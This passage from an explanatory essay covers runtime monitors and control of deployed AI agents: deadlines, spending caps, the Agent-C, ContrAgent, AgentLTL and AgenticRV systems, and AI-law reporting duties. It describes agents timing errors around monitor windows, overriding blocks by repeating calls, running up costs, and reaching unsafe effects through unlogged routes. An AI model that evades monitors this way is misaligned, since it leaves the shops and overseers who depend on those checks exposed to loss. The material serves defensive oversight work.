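By allowing slack, the shop also agrees to accept some loss. With b = 20, the agent can make 20 wrong refunds of $1,000 at the start and then keep making wrong refunds at the 1% rate forever without violating the allowance. Likewise, under a deadline of k entries, the agent can leave every repair until the last permitted entry.

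Limits on recent entries have a different weakness, because an agent can time its errors around them. Suppose the shop allows ten incidents in each block of 1,000 entries (1 to 1,000, 1,001 to 2,000 and so on). The agent can then make ten wrong refunds at the end of one block and ten more at the start of the next, for 20 in a row. The same can happen unintentionally if a batch of fraudulent claims straddles the boundary. A sliding window, which applies the limit to every stretch of 1,000 consecutive entries, prevents the run of 20, but the agent can still make ten wrong refunds in a row, wait 990 entries and do it again.

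### Choosing a deadline

To choose k, the shop has to decide how long it can leave a broken agent running and how many false alarms it can handle. Suppose the agent logs one entry per minute and makes about 1,000 wrong refunds a year. While it works properly, each entry after a wrong refund has a 20% chance of completing the repair, independently of the others. The chance that a repair takes more than k entries is then 0.8ᵏ. If the monitor starts afresh after each alarm, the false alarms are as follows:

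| Deadline k | Chance of missing the deadline | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 107 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 31 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 41 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

If the shop accepts one false alarm a year, it needs a deadline of 31 entries. An agent that has stopped making repairs goes unnoticed for 31 minutes after its next wrong refund. Each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds about ten minutes to this delay.

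If 31 minutes is too long, the shop could shorten the deadline to 20 entries, but it would then have about 12 false alarms a year. If it also sped up repairs, so that the chance of a repair at each entry was 30%, the same deadline would cause fewer than one false alarm a year.

Another option, borrowed from weakly hard systems, is to raise the alarm only if two wrong refunds in a row miss the 20-entry deadline. At the original repair speed, this would cause a false alarm about once in seven or eight years. But the monitor would have to wait for a second wrong refund, which comes about nine hours after the first on average. The rule therefore suits a shop that mainly worries about unrepaired refunds slowly accumulating, but not one that can't risk leaving a broken agent running overnight.

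The false-alarm rates depend on the assumed 20% chance, which could be wrong or change, but the monitor's report that the agent missed a deadline is correct either way.

An engineer who knows firm limits on timing can set a bound without using probabilities. *Finitary Fairness* derives such a bound for two processors from the shortest and longest times their steps can take. For example, if log entries are always at least 5 seconds apart and a repair never takes more than 60 seconds, then 13 entries take at least 65 seconds, so a deadline of 13 entries never causes a false alarm.

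### The unbounded requirement as a design goal

The shop might drop the unbounded requirement once it has a deadline that implies eventual recovery. *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) gives two reasons for using requirements without time bounds. First, they don't depend on how finely a model divides an action into steps. If a software update makes the agent write two log entries per action instead of one, a deadline of 31 entries becomes about twice as strict, while the meaning of "eventually" doesn't change. (The limit on the long-run average lacks this advantage, because extra idle entries lower the average.) Second, they are simpler. The right time limit may depend in a complicated way on the size of the claim, the customer's bank and the day of the week, and "eventually" covers all these cases without listing them.

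The same paper acknowledges the drawback with the example of an elevator that answers every call but takes longer each time, without limit. It meets the unbounded requirement but is useless. This is a good reason not to rely on the unbounded requirement alone. The shop can use both requirements by proving eventual recovery when it designs the agent and monitoring a deadline once the agent is running.

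A proof of recovery that relies on the bank eventually accepting each repair still holds if the bank becomes ten times slower, but the agent would then regularly miss a 31-entry deadline. Similarly, *Finitary Fairness* notes that for any fixed k, it is easy to build a fair scheduler that makes a process wait longer than k turns, so a proof that assumes one particular k doesn't cover all fair schedulers.

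Sometimes a proof that the agent eventually makes a repair also gives a deadline for it. Suppose a model of the agent has 50 states, which record whether a given refund is still outstanding, and in every trace the agent eventually repairs it. The repair must then come within 50 steps. A longer delay would take the agent through the same state twice, and it could repeat that loop forever without making the repair. This argument fails if the proof needs an assumption such as "the bank eventually accepts", because that assumption may be what prevents the agent from repeating the loop.

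The unbounded requirement also still applies after the agent misses a deadline, because eventual recovery still requires the repair. The trace has by then violated the deadline requirement whatever happens next, so the deadline requirement no longer distinguishes an agent that makes the repair one entry late from one that never makes it. If the engineer has proved that the agent recovers, a missed deadline means that the bank is slow or that one of the proof's assumptions is false. The engineer can start by checking whether the bank is still processing the repair.

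## Checking deployed AI agents

A refutable requirement lets the shop detect that its agent has broken a limit, but only after the violation. When the log shows a total of 50.2 against a cap of 50, the bad prefix is already complete. To keep the agent within the cap, a monitor must intervene before the entry that would exceed it, which requires control over the agent's next action.

### What a monitor can prevent

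In 2000 Fred Schneider proved that if all a monitor can do is halt the system, it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor decides whether to halt by reading a finite log, so if it stops a trace at some prefix, it would also stop every other trace that begins with that prefix. Every trace it rejects therefore has a prefix whose continuations it always rejects, which is the definition of a safety property.

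Halting an agent does not help ensure that it eventually corrects its errors. An agent that has not yet corrected a wrong refund could still do so, but a monitor that halts the agent prevents this.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the agent must repair every wrong refund within 31 entries, and a separate clock adds an idle entry every minute. After 30 minutes the monitor can detect that the deadline is about to pass, but it can't stop the clock, and halting the agent won't complete the repair. David Basin and colleagues handled such cases in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013) by separating the actions a monitor can block from the events it can only observe. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a safety property if every violation happens at an action it can block.

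The monitor can block the refund agent's payments, but it can only observe a bank fee that arrives a week later. It can still keep spending within the cap if it sets money aside for the fee when it allows the payment.

### Checking before and after a call

Suppose an agent has a spending cap of $100 and has spent $92. It now proposes a call to an outside service that could cost up to $15.

Suppose an agent has spent $92 of a $100 cap and its next call could cost up to $15. A monitor that checks spending after each call lets this one run. If it costs $15, the total reaches $107, and the monitor correctly reports that the agent has broken the cap and halts it. A monitor that checks the worst case beforehand adds $15 to $92, gets $107 and blocks the call, so the total stays at $92.

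Checking afterwards still enforces a cap, but a higher one. If each call costs at most $15 and the monitor starts a new call only while the total is below $100, the total stays below $115. To hold the total to $100, the shop could keep the simpler check and lower the threshold so that no call starts once the total is above $85.

Checking the worst case can block a call that would have cost only $5. The monitor could instead let the call run with an $8 limit, if the service accepts one, or ask a person.

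Calls that run at the same time need more care. Suppose the agent has spent $80 and proposes two calls of up to $15 each. If the monitor checks each call against the $80, both pass, and the total can reach $110. To prevent this, the monitor can reserve $15 when it approves the first call and release whatever the call doesn't use. It then checks the second call against $95 and makes it wait.

All this assumes that the call can't cost more than $15. Telling a language model to stay within a budget doesn't guarantee that it will, and models often exceed tight budgets. A maximum output length that the provider's software enforces is a much better basis for estimating the worst-case cost.

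### Budgets for AI agents

In late 2025, two AI agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) use this incident in *Agent Contracts* to argue that agents need explicit budgets. Their framework limits each agent's tokens (the word fragments that language models process), calls, running time and spending. After each action, a program outside the agent adds up what the agent has used and halts it if it has reached a limit.

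The program receives the token count for a call to a language model only when the call returns. As Ye and Tan acknowledge, it can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, but it can stop later calls. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it.

That trial was part of an experiment in which three agents worked in turn on each of 50 research topics. Ye and Tan report that no trial violated their "conservation law". The software enforced this law by keeping the sum of the budgets given to the three agents within the overall budget. That limit can hold even when one agent uses more than its share.

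In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. With contracts, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than without. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 50,000-token cap probably contributed little to the reduction in tokens, because it was more than ten times the average use with contracts. The contracts also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three and kept the agents informed of their remaining budget.

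Some costs are known before a call runs. A refund request, for example, includes the amount, so a monitor can add it to the total before any money moves. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system, ContrAgent, that does this. It calculates what its counters would show if the proposed call ran, and blocks the call if those values would break a rule. After blocking a call, it restores the counters to their previous values. In one example, the limit is $42 per refund, and the system blocks a refund of $50.

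Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks with written procedures, some of which forbid what the customer wants. Without supervision, the language model completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98% on the forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much else that only 24% of the permitted tasks succeeded.

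### Rules about the order of actions

Many rules for agents concern the sequence of actions, such as "the agent identifies the customer before it looks up an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Before each call, a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) determines whether the log, with the proposed call added, can still be continued in a way that meets every rule. If it can't, the call would complete a bad prefix, and Agent-C has the language model generate a different call.

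On simulated retail and airline tasks without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both followed them 100% of the time. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from Agent-C's design and covers only the rules that the developers wrote down.

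Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also catch conflicts between them. Suppose an agent must eventually close every dispute it opens, and must never close a dispute after paying a refund. It has opened a dispute and now proposes a refund. Neither rule alone forbids the refund, but after paying it the agent would break the second rule by closing the dispute and the first by leaving it open forever. Agent-C would therefore block the refund.

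ContrAgent checks each rule separately and would allow the refund. It would then block every attempt to close the dispute and report a failure when the session ends. Separate monitors failed in the same way for the smaller shop with its $100 budget. ContrAgent checks for conflicts among its rules before a run, but it would find none here, because the agent can obey both rules by closing the dispute first.

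*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) sorts rules by whether they have a bad prefix. Before each call, the system checks the rules that have one. It checks the others, such as "the agent eventually closes every file it opens", after the run ends.

They tested seven models on artificial tasks of up to 50 calls and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the system blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. The average score rose for five of the seven models (from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example) and fell slightly for the other two. Because the model can override the block, this setting doesn't guarantee compliance even with rules that a monitor could enforce.

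A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 0.53 and Kimi-K2.6's from 0.83 to 0.72, because an agent can't complete the remaining required steps once its run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can itself do harm.

### Sums need more than temporal logic

Temporal logic suits rules about order but not rules about totals, because it combines statements that are true or false at each step and has no operation for adding numbers. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) make this point about a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. For such limits, they recommend languages that can calculate with numbers.

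ContrAgent avoids the problem by keeping the total in a counter, much as a cap monitor keeps the remaining budget. The logic receives only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total is at most 50.

Agent-C's rules describe calls, their arguments and their order, and none of its basic rule types adds up amounts over a run. But the rules can refer to data held by the agent's tools, so a developer could have the shop's database supply the running total. AgentLTL can limit how often the agent calls a tool, but Elkoussy and Perez say their current set of rules doesn't cover limits on resource consumption.

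### Attempts and effects

If a monitor can block calls, its records must distinguish the calls an agent attempts from those that go through. For example, the agent that has spent $92 might propose a call costing $15. If the monitor blocks the call but still adds $15 to the total, it will report that the agent has broken the cap, even though the agent never spent the $15.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds this distinction into AgenticRV, a system that connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. For example, a monitor might check that the agent never requests an unapproved refund. One such request violates this property permanently, even if the system blocks the payment. If the system blocks every call while this monitor reports a violation, that one request stops all later work, including harmless work.

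Ferrando therefore uses an audit monitor to record the attempt and a separate gate to check only whether the current call is acceptable, given what has happened so far. Resetting the monitor after each blocked call would be dangerous because it could also erase approvals, or withdrawals of approval, that later decisions depend on.

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps everything the agent actually does within a safety property if four conditions hold:

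- Every effect passes through a point where the system can hold the call until it has a verdict.
- The system handles checks and effects one at a time, so the gate always works from the true list of completed effects.
- The gate rejects every call whose effect would break the property.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, really does block the call.

The proof goes step by step. At the start there are no effects and the property is intact. A blocked call changes nothing, and a call the gate releases leaves the property intact by the third condition. The two simultaneous $15 calls broke the cap because they violated the second condition.

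Ferrando ran scripted action sequences with 28 safe requests and six unsafe ones. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and blocked reports labelled as secret. The other read the destination and text of each report. All six unsafe requests went through without monitors, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. Neither monitor blocked a safe request. These results show that the parts work together, but because the sequences were scripted, they don't measure how often a real agent would attempt something unsafe.

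The five systems compare as follows:

| System | Rules about order | Running totals | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Contracts | No | Yes | After each action, for tokens and money |
| Agent-C | Yes | Only if a tool supplies the total | Before each call |
| AgentLTL | Yes | Number of calls only | Before each call |
| ContrAgent | Yes | Yes, within a session | Before each call |
| AgenticRV | Yes, with a suitable monitor | Possible with a suitable monitor, but untested | Before each call that it can hold |

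### From one step to a whole deployment

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. The review found that runtime monitoring is the most mature form of enforcement, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The search for studies ended in May 2026, before AgentLTL, ContrAgent and AgenticRV appeared.

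Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that this finding needs replication. Kamath and colleagues got a much better result on tasks from the same family of benchmarks, perhaps because Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one.

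A cap is in theory no harder to monitor over a long run than a short one, because the monitor only has to track the remaining budget. The practical difficulty is keeping that number correct for months, through crashes, updates and changes in the agent's tools.

### Why a cap check can fail in practice

Some of an agent's effects may never reach the log. If the monitor watches only the refund tool, but the agent can also issue gift cards or email instructions to the bank, the shop can lose money while the logged total stays at 0. Ferrando's guarantee likewise excludes calls that bypass the system and anything that happens inside another company's agent. The shop can find missing entries by comparing the log with its bank statements, but only after the money has gone.

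**Counters that restart.** ContrAgent's counters restart with each session. Suppose the shop allows losses of 50 per session and the agent runs 20 sessions a day. The agent can lose 1,000 a day without breaking the limit in any session. To enforce a cap on the whole deployment, the shop has to store the total outside the agent and load it at the start of each session. After a crash, the stored total must also include calls that were still running when it happened.

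Sharing all of a monitor's memory between cases causes the opposite problem. In another of Ferrando's experiments, the agent needed approval for each incident before sending a report about it. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, the monitor let through a report about one incident because a different incident had been approved. A shop therefore needs one shared total for money but a separate record of approvals for each case.

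**Harm that appears later.** So far we have assumed that the log records the cost of a wrong refund at once. In practice, the shop might learn weeks later, from an audit or a complaint, that a refund was wrong. Suppose known losses are $30,000, and 400 refunds of $200 each still await review. If all of them turn out to be wrong, they add $80,000, so the true total is between $30,000 and $110,000. With a cap of $50,000, the log shows neither that the agent has exceeded the cap nor that it has stayed within it so far.

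A cautious monitor could count every refund as a loss until a reviewer clears it. This would keep losses within the cap, but with known losses of 30, only 100 refunds of $200 could await review at once. The shop would have to speed up its reviews, raise the cap or make customers wait.

Some customers with valid claims will give up after a confusing exchange with the agent. No log entry will record their loss, so the log can't refute a limit on how many customers are harmed this way. The shop could set a limit on the number of complaints instead. A log with 51 complaints refutes "at most 50 complaints", but a log with three complaints doesn't show that few customers were harmed.

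Even a measurable quantity can be mislabelled. Ferrando tested this with a secret report that the input described as harmless. The monitor that relied on this label let the report through, while the one that read the text stopped it.

### Legal duties and company commitments

The same test applies to laws and public commitments. Kekatos and colleagues observe that the obligations in the EU's AI Act work as specifications, though they aren't written in a specification language. Whether a record can refute compliance often depends on whether the text contains a number.

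Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

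These duties have the same form as a deadline for repairs, so a log can refute compliance. If a provider becomes aware of an incident on 1 March and the 15-day limit applies, a complete record with no report by the end of 16 March is a bad prefix. But the record has to include when the provider became aware, or it won't show that the deadline started.

Article 73 also lets a provider that needs to report quickly send an incomplete report first and a complete one afterwards, but it sets no deadline for the complete report. Taken literally, the duty to send the complete report is a case of eventual recovery, so no finite record can refute compliance.

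Rules on reviews also differ in whether they use a number or a vague word. SB 53 requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year, so a year without a review proves a violation. Article 9 of the AI Act requires "regular" review of a provider's risk management throughout a system's life but states no period, so no gap between reviews is long enough to contradict the wording. An authority could still decide that three years is too long, but it would be setting that limit itself.

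A finite record can refute a commitment that lasts indefinitely. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A record showing that it had permanently deleted one of these models would refute the commitment, but no record can confirm the commitment while the company still exists.

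| Requirement | Time limit in the text | Can a record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: report a serious incident | 15 days, or less in some cases | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73: complete an incomplete report | None | No |
| AI Act, Article 9: review risk management | "Regular" | Not without a stated period |
| SB 53: report a critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53: review the safety framework | One year | Yes |
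| Anthropic: preserve model weights | The company's lifetime | Yes |

A monitor also needs to know when a duty begins, because an earlier incident can't violate it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment moved the main compliance deadline for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The monitor still needs to know when Article 73 starts to bind a particular provider, because that general deadline doesn't settle it.

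### How to word a verdict

A monitor that reports only "OK" or "violation" doesn't distinguish a requirement that the agent has met so far from one that no log could ever refute. ContrAgent's intermediate verdict, "active", has a similar weakness because it applies both to an agent with nothing outstanding and to one that has owed a customer a confirmation for months. Xiao and colleagues point out that "active" doesn't mean that the agent has done everything required of it.

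Suppose the refund agent has made 5,000 entries. The total cost is 12, and one wrong refund has been outstanding since entry 4,980. The agent has also refunded order 17 twice, the second time at entry 2,204. A monitor could report:

| Requirement | Report |
|---|---|
| The agent never refunds an order twice | Refuted at entry 2,204 |
| Total cost is at most 50 | No violation so far; total 12 |
| The agent repairs every wrong refund within 31 entries | No violation so far; one repair pending since entry 4,980 and due by entry 5,011 |
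| The agent eventually repairs every wrong refund | One repair pending since entry 4,980 |
| The long-run average is at most 0.01 | Cannot be decided by observation; average so far 0.0024 |

Anyone can use the entry number to check a "refuted" verdict. The report should use a different word for a blocked attempt. If the gate had stopped the second refund of order 17, the agent would not have broken the first requirement, and the report should say that it attempted the refund.

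"No violation so far" is informative only if the log could have shown a violation. No finite log can show that an agent has violated a limit on its long-run average, so the statement would be true of every log, and a reader could easily mistake it for good news. The average so far is still worth reporting as evidence for a statistical test.

A reader can act on "pending since" even when there is no deadline. A repair pending for 20 entries is probably routine, while one pending for 20 months calls for an investigation. If nothing is pending, the log shows only that the agent has repaired every recorded wrong refund so far.

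A verdict should also include the tools and period the log covers, and whether any entries are missing. When AgenticRV fails to deliver events to a monitor, it marks that monitor as out of sync instead of letting it continue with old data. Missing entries affect some verdicts more than others. A cap monitor that has lost an hour of the log can still report "refuted" if the recorded costs total more than 50, because the missing costs could only raise the total. If the recorded costs total less than 50, it can report "no violation so far" only for the entries it has read.
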